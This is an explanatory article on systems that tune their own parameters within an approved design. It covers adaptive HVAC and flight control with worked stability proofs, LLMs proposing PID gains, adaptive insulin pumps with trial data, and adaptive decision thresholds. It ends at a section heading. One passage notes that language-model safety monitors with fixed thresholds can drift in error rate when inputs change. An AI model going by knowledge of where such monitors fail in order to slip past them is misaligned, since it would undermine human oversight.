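# Fixed-structure adaptation: deployed AI systems that tune their own parameters within an approved design

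## What stays fixed and what changes while the system runs

In fixed-structure adaptation, an automatic system changes some of its own parameters while it runs. Engineers choose the system's form, its objective and the rule for revising the parameters. The running system then applies that rule to the data it gathers, without anyone releasing a new version. The practice comes from adaptive control, a branch of engineering. *From Model-Based and Adaptive Control to Evolving Fuzzy Control* (Leite, Škrjanc and Gomide, 2025) dates the beginnings of adaptive control to the 1950s, and *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes its goal as controlling uncertain systems in real time.

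The heating and cooling controllers in many office buildings are an example. Those sold by Johnson Controls hold a temperature near a chosen value by opening and closing a valve. Two numbers determine how strongly and how persistently the controller reacts to an error, and a tuning algorithm, PRAC+, keeps revising both. According to Johnson Controls' *Pattern Recognition Adaptive Control (PRAC+) Overview* (2022), the algorithm slows the response if the temperature swings widely back and forth, and speeds it up if the response is small and a large error remains. The revisions continue as the seasons change, dirt builds up in a heat exchanger and valves wear, so a controller set up in January may have different numbers by July.

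Control engineers call the thing being controlled the plant, which here is the coil, the duct and the air. A sensor measures the temperature, and the controller compares the reading with the desired value, or setpoint, and moves the valve to shrink the difference. This is called feedback, or closed-loop control. An open-loop controller sends a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what the plant does. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* that researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, say "policy" where control engineers say "controller".

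The heating controller uses one of the commonest formulas in industry, proportional-integral control:

u = K × (e + accumulated error / T)

The output u is the valve position, e is the present error, K is the gain and T is the integral time. With a gain of 5 percentage points of valve opening per degree, an error of two degrees moves the valve by 10 points at once, and a gain of 20 would move it by 40. A small but lasting error also moves the valve as it accumulates, and a shorter integral time makes that happen sooner. The room stays cold for a long time if the gain is too low, and the temperature overshoots and swings if it is too high.

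Gain and integral time are parameters, and θ (theta) stands for all the numbers a system may change during operation. Other systems adapt other parameters, such as an alarm's threshold, the reading at which it goes off, or a neural network's weights, which can number in the billions and each scale one signal passing through the network. A controller family is the set of all controllers obtainable by varying the parameters of one formula or architecture. The objective is the designer's measure of success. In Seem and Haugstad's *Pattern recognition adaptive controller and method used in HVAC control*, a patent on this kind of heating controller, the objective is to minimize the total gap over time between the setpoint and the measured value.

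An adaptive system therefore has two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop uses feedback to move the valve, and the outer loop adjusts the parameters that determine how the valve responds to feedback. The outer loop's algorithm is called the update rule, and the speed at which it may change the parameters is the adaptation rate. In the Omnipod 5 insulin pump, the two loops run at different intervals. According to Omnipod's *SmartAdjust™ Technology*, the pump raises, lowers or pauses insulin delivery every five minutes in response to glucose readings. It recalculates the baseline for those doses, the adaptive basal rate, only when the user replaces the Pod, the disposable unit worn on the skin. It bases the new rate on the insulin the user has received.

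### A general formula and five levels

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, wrote down a general form that covers the heating valve, the insulin pump and an AI agent with software tools:

u = π_α(I; θ, ζ)

Here u is again the output, such as a valve position, a dose or a command. The symbol I stands for the information available at that moment: sensor readings, the system's memory, the results of any tools it has called, and messages from people or other systems. The function π (pi) is the controller, which turns information into output. The subscript α (alpha) identifies which controller or architecture is active, θ is the set of parameters, and ζ (zeta) describes the objective, including priorities and safety margins. For the heating controller, α always refers to the proportional-integral formula, θ consists of K and T, and ζ is the instruction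 to stay close to the setpoint.

A running system might change four things in this scheme:

- its parameters, θ
- its choice of controller, α
- its workflow, meaning which tools or modules it uses and in what order, which shapes the information in I
- its objective, ζ

Eslami and Yu rank systems by their authority over these items. They ask which ones the designer has fixed, which ones the system may select from a prepared set, and which ones it may create. Skill does not enter into the ranking, so an excellent controller with frozen settings sits at the bottom. Their five levels are:

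1. The system reacts by rules that the designer wrote, with fixed parameters.
2. The system adapts its parameters and its memory inside a fixed structure.
3. The system selects among controllers, tools and objectives that the designer prepared.
4. The system assembles its own workflow out of modules, for example by putting an estimator or a safety filter into the loop.
5. The system generates new objectives, workflows or controllers, within limits that outside governance imposes.

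Level 2 consists of changes to parameters and changes to memory, and fixed-structure adaptation is the parameter part. Memory can change behaviour even when every parameter stays the same. For example, an assistant that stores a note about a user will answer that user differently the next day with the same weights. The two parts are not always easy to separate. The insulin pump keeps a record of past doses, which is memory, and uses it to compute its basal rate, which is a parameter. In one version of Eslami and Yu's paper, a level-2 system can also shift the weighting inside an objective, say between safety and efficiency, within bounds that the designer sets. Strict fixed-structure adaptation excludes this because the objective stays as approved.

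### How it differs from scheduling, retraining and switching

Aircraft have long changed their gains in flight without adapting in this sense. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, a NASA paper (Jacklin, 2008), describes the usual method, gain scheduling. Engineers work out a set of gains for each of a finite number of flight conditions and store the sets in a table. In flight, the computer uses airspeed, altitude and configuration to look up the right set. The controller is non-adaptive at any one condition, so engineers can check each stored set in simulation and in the air before an airline relies on it. Gain scheduling is level 1 in Eslami and Yu's ranking because a fixed rule picks among fixed gains.

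An adaptive controller has no such table. Engineers can run frozen-parameter tests, in which they hold the controller's parameters fixed and test how it behaves, for as many settings as they have time for. These tests show how the controller behaves at those settings, but not which settings the update rule will produce in service.

Retraining also produces new parameter values, often far more of them at once, but it happens outside operation. A developer fits, tests and releases a new version. *Technology-Enabled, Evidence-Driven, and Patient-Centered*, an article on the regulation of medical software, distinguishes "locked" algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input, from continuous-learning algorithms, which change in real time with no controlled release of versions. *ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for robots, makes the same distinction. In its example, a robot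 that delivers meals in a care home may change its behaviour only through numbered releases, each of which has to pass regression tests (checks that the new version still does what the old one did).

Some systems tune themselves only part of the time. Seem and Haugstad distinguish continuous adaptation from auto-tuning, in which an operator starts a tuning procedure and the controller finds its own values, then keeps them until the next procedure. A technician can also stop continuous adaptation. Johnson Controls' *Disabling PRAC+ Loop Tuning* (2022) suggests that on some plants the owner let the algorithm run until control is stable and then switch it off by changing one setting from "True" to "False".

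Switching between controllers changes α but not the contents of each controller. Engineers can test every controller on the list, but Eslami and Yu show that alternating too quickly between two sound controllers can make a plant unstable. Leite and colleagues describe systems that add or revise their own rules as data arrive, so their structure grows while they run. They recommend first running such a change in shadow mode, without control of the plant, or sending it to a human reviewer. PRAC+, by contrast, applies its new gains immediately.

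Changing a system's objective changes what counts as good performance. The Omnipod flyer lists five glucose targets, from 110 to 150 mg/dL, and the user, not the update rule, picks one. The manufacturer sought clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to add a sixth target of 100 mg/dL and change the algorithm, according to Patient Care Online's *FDA Clears Omnipod 5 Algorithm Updates, Adding 100 mg/dL Target Glucose Option*. In contrast, every pump in use recalculates its basal rate at each Pod change without new clearance.

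| Arrangement | What changes | When | Who or what decides | Does each version undergo tests before use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-structure adaptation | Parameter values within one controller family | During operation, continually or at set events | The update rule, from operating data | No. Engineers test the rule and a sample of settings |
| Gain scheduling | Which stored set of gains is active | During operation, when measured conditions change | A table that engineers prepared | Yes, for each stored set |
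| Retraining | Usually the weights, sometimes the architecture too | Between releases | The developer | Yes, as a separate step before release |
| Switching between controllers | Which controller is active | During operation, according to context | The system, from a prepared list | Each controller, yes. Each sequence of switches, usually not |
| Changing the objective | What the system tries to achieve | During operation or in a new release | The user or the system, from a list; the developer, for a new option | For listed options, yes. For objectives that the system generates itself, no |

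### Why designers want it

The plainest reason to tune parameters during operation is that the system being controlled can change. Vernade and colleagues work through a simulated joint whose friction suddenly drops. The controller's formula for how hard to push uses three numbers, which multiply the desired position, the actual position and the speed. The target is a fast response with no overshoot. By their equations, the multiplier on speed that gives exactly this response is 0 while friction is high and −19.8 once it is low. If that multiplier stays at 0 after the drop, even with the other two numbers at their ideal values, the joint oscillates around the desired position and its swing shrinks by only about 6 per cent per cycle. The same formula can give the target response in both conditions, but only if its numbers change.

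In buildings, the changes are slower, and ignoring them mostly costs money. Johnson Controls, which sells PRAC+, claims in *Benefits of PRAC+ Adaptive Tuning* (2019) that it ends manual retuning when seasons, loads or equipment change, lowers energy use, and reduces wear because a valve that oscillates less lasts longer. *Field and Laboratory Results for a New Pattern Recognition Adaptive Controller* (1997) gives these claims some support from the field, reporting tests on air pressure and air temperature, and successful tuning in offices, schools, hospitals and sports stadiums.

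Damage is a harder case because nobody can list its forms in advance. Jacklin points out that a gain table would need an infinite number of entries to cover every degree of control-surface failure and every kind of damage to an aircraft or engine. He considers it more efficient to assume the controller's structure and let a learning algorithm find values that work in the current situation. But he writes that good practice is to use a non-adaptive design wherever one performs acceptably, and he warns that software able to rescue a damaged aircraft could also make a healthy one unflyable if it malfunctioned.

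People differ from one another as well as over time. Omnipod has no history for a new user, so it starts with a cautious estimate and limits the maximum amount of insulin. After the first Pod change, it uses the user's own insulin history instead, and later edits to the basal rates programmed at setup don't affect the algorithm. Vernade and colleagues give the examples of prostheses and exoskeletons, which must adjust to their wearer, and robots that must adjust to changing terrain or unfamiliar loads.

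### What an approval covers

Adaptive control assumes, as Leite and colleagues state explicitly, that for every condition the plant might be in, some setting of the fixed structure meets the specification. An engineer or regulator who approves the structure accepts that such settings exist. But the update rule may not find them, and the same structure also allows bad ones. In the low-friction joint, the three-term formula stays the same, but any multiplier on speed above 0.2 adds energy to the motion, so that with the other numbers unchanged the swings grow instead of dying out.

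Approving the update rule as well narrows the matter considerably. In the simplest case the rule is a function Φ (phi) that computes the next setting from the present one and the latest data:

next θ = Φ(present θ, data)

A reviewer can read Φ, test it, and reconstruct any past setting from the starting value and a complete record of the data. This is a good reason to treat an adaptive system as one approved system rather than a series of unapproved ones. But the data do not yet exist on the day of approval. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the modification of a system that keeps learning on the market as "a process whose trajectory the provider can bound but not fully predict". *ARC* makes the same point about robots that learn on site, which may be substantively different on day 90 from the machine an assessor examined on the first day. It proposes an authorisation that lapses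 when current performance no longer supports it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise finds that certification based only on a pre-deployment snapshot is poorly suited to systems that change after release.

One way to bound the process is a parameter envelope, an approved set of values that the parameters must stay within. Seem and Haugstad describe such a limit in EXACT, an earlier pattern recognition adaptive controller. They acknowledge that it prevents extreme values caused by hardware or software errors, but object that it also excludes better values outside the range. In their own design, they aimed to avoid using an envelope.

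An envelope would not by itself prevent a controller from adapting to normal conditions in a way that makes it slow to respond to a failure. Data centres often have two cooling systems, either of which can carry the whole load. Normally each works at less than half capacity, and PRAC+ tunes the controllers for that condition. If one system fails, the other must take over the whole load, and its controllers respond sluggishly because they are tuned for normal running. Johnson Controls' *Redundant Systems* (2022) advises owners to turn adaptation off in such buildings and tune by hand, accepting more oscillation in normal running in return for a quick response when a system fails. The problem occurs even though the formula and objective are the approved ones and the tuning algorithm has found good values for the data it received.

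Whether approving the structure and the update rule amounts to approving the behaviour depends on how much the behaviour can vary across parameter settings, and on which settings the update rule can reach from the operating data. For a valve with two adjustable numbers, an engineer can come close to checking the whole range of settings. A neural network with billions of weights also has a fixed structure, but that structure may rule out very little behaviour.

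## How a controller adjusts its own gains

If a plant has one unknown parameter and its controller has one gain, a designer can work out on paper how the update rule will change the gain.

### One gain and one unknown

Let x be the plant's deviation from its setpoint, and suppose that it changes according to

x' = ax + u

Here x' is the rate of change of x per second, u is the controller's output, and a is a constant. The designer knows only that a lies between 0 and 3. With no control and a = 2, any deviation grows about sevenfold every second. The controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation:

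u = −θx

Together the two equations give x' = (a − θ)x, so the deviation shrinks if θ is larger than a and grows if θ is smaller. The update rule is

θ' = gx²

where g is the adaptation rate, a positive number. The gain rises whenever there is a deviation, and rises faster when the deviation is large. The rule uses neither a nor the limits 0 and 3.

It seems plausible that θ will climb past a and that x will then die away. To prove it, control engineers use a Lyapunov function, named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. This is a quantity V that can never be negative and that depends on the state of the whole system, here x and θ together. If V can only fall, the system cannot run away. A suitable choice is

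V = x²/2 + (θ − a − k)²/(2g)

where k is any positive number. As time passes, the first term changes at the rate x times x', which is (a − θ)x². The second changes at the rate (θ − a − k)θ'/g, which is (θ − a − k)x² because θ' contains a factor g that cancels. Adding them gives

V' = (a − θ)x² + (θ − a − k)x² = −kx²

The plant's unknown constant a has dropped out, so V falls whenever x is not zero, whatever the value of a. Only the designer uses V; the controller never computes it, and could not without knowing a.

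Since V never rises, x and θ stay within finite limits. V also cannot fall by more than its starting value, so the area under x² over all future time is finite. Because x changes at a limited rate, its spikes cannot become ever narrower without also shrinking, so x must go to zero. This last step is called Barbalat's lemma.

The proof does not show that θ approaches a + k, and it could not, because k was arbitrary. Setting k to zero shows where θ does go. V' is then zero, so x²/2 + (θ − a)²/(2g) keeps its starting value for ever, and once x has vanished the gain must be

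final θ = a + √((starting θ − a)² + g × (starting x)²)

With a = 2, g = 1 and a starting gain of 0, a starting deviation of 1 leads to a final gain of 4.24, and a starting deviation of 3 leads to 5.61. The plant and the rule are the same in both cases, and both gains hold the deviation at zero, but neither is the true value of any plant parameter.

The deviation is largest as θ passes a, and the same equation gives this maximum. The table shows the maximum for different adaptation rates, with a = 2, a starting deviation of 1 and a starting gain of 0.

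| Adaptation rate g | Largest deviation | Final gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.40 | 4.02 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 5.74 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 12.20 |

With slow adaptation, the deviation grows to more than six times its starting size, although the proof applies to that row as much as to the others. Fast adaptation almost prevents this growth but ends with a high gain, which makes the loop less tolerant of delay between measurement and action. With the gain frozen at 4.24, the loop stays stable for delays of up to 0.29 seconds. At 12.20, the limit is 0.12 seconds.

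The formula u = −θx does little to restrain behaviour by itself. With a gain of 1, for example, the deviation grows without limit when a is 2. The update rule and starting conditions make the limits much tighter. With g set to 1, a starting gain of 0 and a starting deviation no larger than 1, the gain stays below about 6.2 and the deviation below about 3.2 for every a up to 3. These bounds give a parameter envelope that follows from the mathematics, without any separate limit in the software.

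A fixed gain of 4 would also stabilize every plant in this range. Adaptation is useful when the range is unknown or when a gain of 4 would be more forceful than necessary. For example, if a = 0 and the starting deviation is 1, the adaptive gain stops rising at 1. The proof also assumes that measurements are exact, there is no delay, a is constant, and the designer knows the strength and direction of the output. Because x² is never negative, this rule can only raise the gain. Sensor noise alone would therefore raise it indefinitely, which is an example of parameter drift.

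### Following a reference model

Bringing a deviation to zero is often not enough. A pilot or a machine operator gives commands and expects the plant to respond at a certain speed. In model reference adaptive control, the designer writes that expectation down as a second, imaginary plant, which runs in software beside the real one:

xₘ' = −mxₘ + mr

Here r is the command, xₘ is the ideal response and m sets its speed. The controller for the real plant is u = −θx + mr, and the mismatch is e = x − xₘ. With θ equal to a + m, the real plant would behave exactly like the model. The update rule is

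θ' = gex

When x is positive, the gain rises if x is above the ideal response, making the controller push down harder, and falls if x is below it. The proof works as before. With V = e²/2 + (θ − a − m)²/(2g), the unknown terms cancel and V' = −me², so the mismatch e goes to zero. If the command and the model both stay at zero, e equals x and the system reduces to the first example.

An older method, the MIT rule, moves each gain in the direction that reduces e²/2 fastest. That direction depends on how sensitive the mismatch e is to each gain. This sensitivity depends on the unknown plant, so designers approximate it. The MIT rule has no general stability proof. Deriving the update from a Lyapunov function avoids the approximation but requires assuming a particular form for the plant.

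The correct gain in this design is a + m, but θ reaches it only under some commands. If r stays at a constant nonzero value, x settles at that value too. Any error in θ would then cause a mismatch, so the rule removes that error. If r is zero, x decays to zero and θ stops at whatever value it has reached.

### Estimating the plant first

The form of model reference control described above adjusts the gain directly. A self-tuning controller instead estimates the plant's unknown parameters from data, then computes the gain as if the estimate were correct.

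Suppose the plant now moves in steps, with next x = cx + u, and suppose the true c is 1.5. The designer wants the deviation to halve at every step. With ĉ for the current estimate of c, the controller is

u = −(ĉ − 0.5)x

The usual estimator is recursive least squares. "Least squares" means choosing the ĉ that minimizes the sum of squared prediction errors, and "recursive" means updating the answer with each new reading without going back over the old ones. Each step uses four equations:

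prediction error = (next x − u) − ĉx

L = Px / (λ + Px²)

new ĉ = ĉ + L × prediction error

new P = (1 − Lx)P / λ

P measures how uncertain the estimate is, and L determines how far one new reading moves it. The forgetting factor λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes old readings count less. At λ = 0.9, a reading from ten steps ago has about 35 per cent of the newest one's weight. At λ = 1, all readings count equally, which suits a plant that never changes.

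Start with x = 1, ĉ = 1, P = 1 and λ = 0.9. The gain is 0.5, so u is −0.5 and the next x is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Subtracting u leaves 1.5, where the estimate predicted 1, so the prediction error is 0.5. L is 1/1.9, or 0.526, and the estimate rises by 0.263. The next steps follow in the same way:

| Step | Deviation x | Estimate ĉ | Gain ĉ − 0.5 | Uncertainty P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
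| 1 | 1.000 | 1.263 | 0.763 | 0.526 |
| 2 | 0.737 | 1.351 | 0.851 | 0.369 |
| 3 | 0.479 | 1.378 | 0.878 | 0.335 |
| 4 | 0.298 | 1.387 | 0.887 | 0.343 |
| 5 | 0.182 | 1.391 | 0.891 | 0.369 |

The estimate stalls at about 1.39, short of 1.5. The example contains no noise, so it stops there only because x has become too small to reveal anything more about c. The control is still good, although the deviation shrinks by about 39 per cent at each step instead of the intended 50.

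From step 4 onwards, P rises again because the estimator keeps discounting old readings by the forgetting factor while the new ones contain almost no information. After thirty more quiet steps, P is about 8.5. If the deviation then jumps to 1, L is 0.90, compared with 0.29 at step 5, so an error in that reading shifts the estimate three times as far.

### Persistent excitation

Control theorists call the missing condition persistent excitation. For one parameter, it requires the sum of x² over every stretch of a certain length to stay above some fixed positive number. A controller that works well removes the movement in x that its estimator relies on. In the self-tuning example, the sum falls from 2.9 over the first ten steps to less than 0.0004 over the next ten.

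With several parameters, the signals must not only move but also vary in enough independent ways. Suppose that the model reference controller has two adjustable gains, u = −θ₁x + θ₂r, and that a is 2. Under a constant command, the plant sits exactly on target for any pair of gains (θ₁, θ₂) with θ₁ above 2 and θ₁ − θ₂ = 2, such as (4, 2), (10, 8) or (2.1, 0.1). After a change of command, the first pair covers 63 per cent of the distance to the new target in half a second, the second in an eighth of a second and the third in ten seconds. During months of steady operation, all three pairs would give identical records to the update rule and to any inspector who looked only at tracking error.

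One remedy is to disturb the plant deliberately by adding a test signal to the command. In *L1 Adaptive Flight Control System*, Xargay, Hovakimyan and colleagues call this a "no-go" for reliable flight control because strong test signals can make the aircraft behave badly, make its structure flex, and increase the risk that the pilot and control system work against each other. They could also make matters worse on a damaged aircraft.

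Xargay and colleagues write that conventional adaptive controllers also become less robust as they adapt faster, so these controllers have been used mainly where conditions change slowly. Their alternative, L1 adaptive control, estimates the disturbance very fast but passes the control signal through a low-pass filter, which removes rapid changes before they reach the control surfaces. The filter, not the adaptation rate, sets the balance between performance and robustness. The method needs no test signals.

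Pilots tested an adaptive controller in a simulator of a NASA research aircraft, a scale model of an airliner. They had to reach a nose angle of 8 degrees to the airflow within a second and hold it. With the aircraft intact, the adaptive controller and the non-adaptive baseline performed about equally well. When the simulation removed all of the aircraft's natural pitch stability, the adaptive controller got a rating of 4 on a scale where 10 means uncontrollable, while the baseline came close to 10. The results are preliminary because the pilots flew each task without training or repetition.

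### Language models as tuners

In all of these methods the update rule is a short formula. Since 2025, several groups have replaced that formula with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) describes the most defensible arrangement. A conventional controller acts every few milliseconds, and the LLM reads measurements, logs and instructions and sets θ every few seconds or minutes. θ keeps its last value between calls to the LLM.

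Unlike a formula, an LLM can produce different settings from the same data, and it can produce a setting that looks plausible but is wrong. Because its answers vary, a reviewer cannot reconstruct past settings from the data alone, so the operator must also record every answer the LLM gives.

In *Agentic AI for Real-Time Adaptive PID Control of a Servo Motor* (Arif and Rahim, 2025), two LLMs tuned the controller of a real motor. PID stands for proportional-integral-derivative control, which adds to the heating controller's formula a third term that responds to how fast the error is changing. The control loop ran 500 times a second while the motor followed a command that switched direction every few seconds. One LLM monitored the performance figures and decided whether the motor needed tuning, and the other proposed new values for the three gains within a safe range. The software also capped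 the motor's voltage at 8 volts in either direction. Starting from deliberately poor gains, the LLMs reduced the standard measures of error. The method uses no mathematical model of the motor, so a Lyapunov proof like those above can't be applied to it.

Simulated plants allow larger tests. Shou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes*, tested two commercial LLMs on 200 badly tuned processes. The LLM received a description of the response, proposed gains, and revised them after seeing the result, for up to eight rounds. An attempt passed if the output settled with an overshoot below 15 per cent and a lasting error below 1 per cent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on 75 of 100 simpler processes and 79 of 100 more complex ones, and Qwen3.7-Plus on 89 and 77. A standard formula that computes gains from a model of the process had a smaller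 accumulated error than either LLM in all four cases the paper shows in detail. The formula had the advantage of an exact model, which is rarely available for a real plant.

Before training with simulated feedback, a much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, passed only 13 and 18 of the cases. When it failed, it repeated the same gains in every later round, and 25 of its 31 successes exactly matched gains from the examples in its instructions. After the training, which gave the lowest possible reward to any gains that failed a mathematical stability test, its first proposal passed in 94 per cent of cases. The stability test treats the parameters as fixed and applies to a process whose equations are known, so it does not cover gains that keep changing. Eslami and Yu point out that existing Lyapunov arguments can cover changing gains if the parameters change slowly enough.

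How well an LLM picks gains also depends heavily on the model. In *Benchmarking and Reasoning Distillation of Large Language Models for Feedback Controller Design*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested six LLMs on 132 simulated systems with up to six moving parts, allowing three attempts each. The best, from OpenAI's GPT family, designed a successful controller 94.8 per cent of the time, and the worst, a Qwen model, 50.0 per cent. Much of the gap came from the choice of gains. The standard for success was lenient about overshoot, since a response could swing to twice the target and still pass if it settled within 2 per cent by the last second.

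Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs-guided adaptive compensator*, argue that using an LLM to tune gains offers little advantage over ordinary optimization. In their method, which borrows from model reference control, a person shows the LLM how a well-behaved reference system and an unfamiliar one respond. The LLM then writes an extra term, the compensator, to add to the existing controller's output, and revises it after each trial. This goes beyond fixed-structure adaptation because the LLM chooses the form of the term as well as its numbers. It is also closer to repeated redesign than to continuous adaptation, because a person runs each trial and passes the result back.

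They compared this with asking the LLM to design a complete adaptive controller. On a robot arm with one joint driven by air-powered artificial muscles, the compensator succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts and the complete controller in 20 per cent. With two joints, the figures were 70 and 0 per cent, and on a humanoid robot's shoulder they were 60 and 10 per cent. In the humanoid test, the compensator adjusted a simulation to match the real joint, so the real joint was not under adaptive control. The conventional model reference controller also tracked well on the arm under both loads tested, although the researchers found it laborious to design.

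Zhou and colleagues also give a Lyapunov analysis of one compensator and describe the result as "regionally asymptotic stability". This result is much weaker than V' = −kx². Their V is guaranteed to fall only where a weighted sum of the position and velocity errors exceeds 15 in size and has the same sign as the velocity error, so the analysis gives no guarantee near zero error, where a working controller spends most of its time. It also leaves out one of the compensator's terms and fixes the strength of the plant's response at 1, although the actual strength varies between 0 and 4. In simulation, the compensator worked on several systems of similar form and failed on one with a different structure.

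Du and Chan call the general lack of stability proofs the field's central open problem. They offer a conditional argument, which they describe as a template rather than a theorem. If the loop can absorb moderate disturbances when θ has its ideal value, and if the LLM's errors are bounded, then the deviation stays within a limit that grows with the size of those errors and the time between calls. The second condition is difficult to apply to gains. In the scalar example, an error in θ changes the output by that error times x, so the disturbance grows with the deviation. If the ideal gain is 4 and a is 2, an LLM that sets the gain 2.5 too low makes the plant unstable, and the deviation can keep growing until the next call.

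*When control meets large language models* (2026), a review, is more optimistic. It describes tuning by repeated feedback as "ensuring convergence toward the desired performance while maintaining stability". The experiments show improvement in many cases, but they do not show that tuning guarantees convergence or stability. Shou and colleagues cite a water-tank study in which an LLM could not regulate the tank directly. When it only adjusted the gains of a PID controller, whose formula stayed fixed, the response improved under normal conditions, but the gain changes became irregular once the sensor began to drift. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) recommends leaving routine control of a distillation column to a conventional method and calling the LLM only in unusual conditions, with a safety check on every proposal. It leaves testing this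 combination to later work.

### Insulin pumps that adjust to the wearer

Automated insulin pumps already adapt in everyday use, with older and simpler algorithms than LLMs. They control blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages organs over the years. Too much causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can lead to confusion, seizures and unconsciousness within hours. An algorithm might learn a wearer's response faster by deliberately raising and lowering glucose, but that would be dangerous, so it has to learn from meals, exercise and ordinary daily variation.

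Omnipod 5 recalculates one parameter, the baseline insulin rate, at each change of Pod. The iLet, made by Beta Bionics, determines more automatically. According to *Closed-loop therapy*, a review of such systems, it has one algorithm for baseline insulin, another for corrections when glucose is high and a third for meals. *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) reports that it starts with only the wearer's body weight and continually adapts its doses to the wearer. The wearer announces a meal as "usual for me", "more" or "less", and the pump immediately delivers about 75 per cent of the insulin it estimates for that meal.

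The wearer cannot change any dose. The only objective the wearer can adjust is the glucose target, which is normally 120 mg/dL, can be raised or lowered by 10 mg/dL, and can differ for part of the day. If the glucose sensor stops sending data, the pump continues with the baseline profile it has learned, so past adaptation determines the baseline dose when there is no feedback to correct it. The algorithms also have a maximum dose to guard against overdose. During the trial, two children had long periods of high glucose while the pump delivered all the insulin it was allowed to, and doctors prescribed a separate long-acting insulin for them.

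The trial ran for 13 weeks at 16 centres in the United States. Russell and colleagues randomly assigned 219 people to the iLet and 107 to their usual insulin treatment with a continuous glucose monitor. Participants were aged 6 to 79. About 30 per cent of the comparison group already used a partly automated pump, which made the comparison more demanding than one against injections alone.

| Outcome | iLet | Usual care |
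|---|---|---|
| HbA1c (average glucose over recent months), start to end | 7.9% to 7.3% | 7.7% to 7.7% |
| Time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, start to follow-up | 51% to 65% | 51% to 54% |
| Median time below 54 mg/dL during the trial | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Severe hypoglycaemia, number of events | 10 in 10 people | 3 in 2 people |
| Severe hypoglycaemia per 100 person-years | 17.7 | 10.8 |

After adjustment, HbA1c was 0.5 percentage points lower with the iLet, and wearers spent 2.6 more hours a day in the desired range. The difference appeared within the first four weeks and then stayed stable, which is some evidence that adaptation did not make control worse on average over the period.

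The trial doesn't settle whether the iLet raises the risk of severe hypoglycaemia, meaning episodes in which a person needs someone else's help. The rate was about 1.6 times as high with the iLet, but there were only 13 events in all, so the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.39). Both rates were below the 24.1 events per 100 person-years that a large US diabetes registry had recorded using a stricter definition. The sensor readings are more reassuring because they met the trial's requirement that time below 54 mg/dL be no more than one percentage point higher with the iLet.

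The iLet group spent less time with high glucose overall than the usual-care group. It had 214 reported episodes of high glucose and the usual-care group had 2, but these counts are not comparable. Nearly all the episodes came from failures of the infusion set, the tube and small cannula that deliver the insulin, and the protocol required reports of such failures only from the iLet group. Beta Bionics supplied the devices, and two of the researchers were its employees and shareholders.

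The trial had no group using an iLet whose parameters stayed frozen after the first few weeks. Its results therefore support the approval of the adaptive pump as a whole, but do not show how much of the benefit came from continued adaptation. The trial also lasted only thirteen weeks, while people may wear the device for years.

Later studies of the iLet add less evidence than their number suggests. *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*, a meta-analysis, pools four 13-week studies and reports reductions in HbA1c of 0.5 to 0.6 points. The four studies are probably not independent, because Russell's group had published separate papers on the adults and children in its own trial. Ninety people from the usual-care group later switched to the iLet for 13 weeks, and their glucose control improved compared with their own earlier results, without more hypoglycaemia, according to *Review wetenschappelijk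 congres American Diabetes Association*, a Dutch conference report. When *Closed-loop therapy* appeared, nobody had published an analysis of the iLet in everyday use.

Other pumps have more long-term and everyday evidence. *Two Years with a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* (Criego, Carlson and colleagues, 2024) followed children, adolescents and adults on Omnipod 5 for two years, with no comparison group. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G uses a PID controller that accounts for insulin already delivered and learns from the wearer's data. *Closed-loop therapy* cites records from more than 100,000 of its users, who spent on average 72 per cent of the time in the desired glucose range and 2 per cent below it. Results like these across so many users make a common, serious fault in the adaptation unlikely. But the average could hide a small group for whom the pump had settled on poor settings,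 and finding them would require each wearer's record of glucose and parameter values.

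## How a decision threshold adjusts itself

Many deployed systems adapt a single number, the threshold that turns a frozen model's score for each case into an action, such as sounding an alarm, holding a payment or sending an insurance claim to a human. Often, though, the operator sets the threshold only once. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), for instance, describes language-model monitors whose threshold is set from a fixed set of labelled examples, on the assumption that cases in deployment follow the same distribution. If the cases change, the same threshold can produce a very different error rate.

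An adaptive threshold moves after each outcome. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced a simple rule for this, called adaptive conformal inference. The proof of its guarantee is only a few lines long.

### From scores to decisions

An insurer might use a frozen model to estimate the probability that a claim is valid. Each possible answer, "pay" or "refuse", gets a score of 1 minus its estimated probability. If the model puts 80 per cent on "pay", that answer scores 0.2 and "refuse" scores 0.8. The system keeps every answer that scores no higher than the cut-off q. If q is 0.5, only "pay" remains, and the insurer pays automatically. If q is 0.85, both remain, and the claim goes to a human.

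Conformal prediction is a family of methods for setting q from past data. The system takes the scores that the right answers received in past claims and sets q so that a share 1 − α of them lie at or below it. Here α is an error level, unrelated to the label for the active controller in the earlier general formula. An error is a claim for which the system did not keep the right answer. With α at 0.1, about 10 per cent of claims will be errors, as long as new claims resemble old ones.

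Adaptive conformal inference keeps the 10 per cent as a target and moves α:

next α = present α + η × (target − error)

The error term is 1 if the last claim was an error and 0 otherwise, and η (eta) is the adaptation rate. With η at 0.01, an error lowers α by 0.009, which raises q and sends more claims to humans. A claim without an error raises α by 0.001. Nine of these increases offset the decrease from one error, so α stays level when one claim in ten is an error.

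### Why the average error approaches the target

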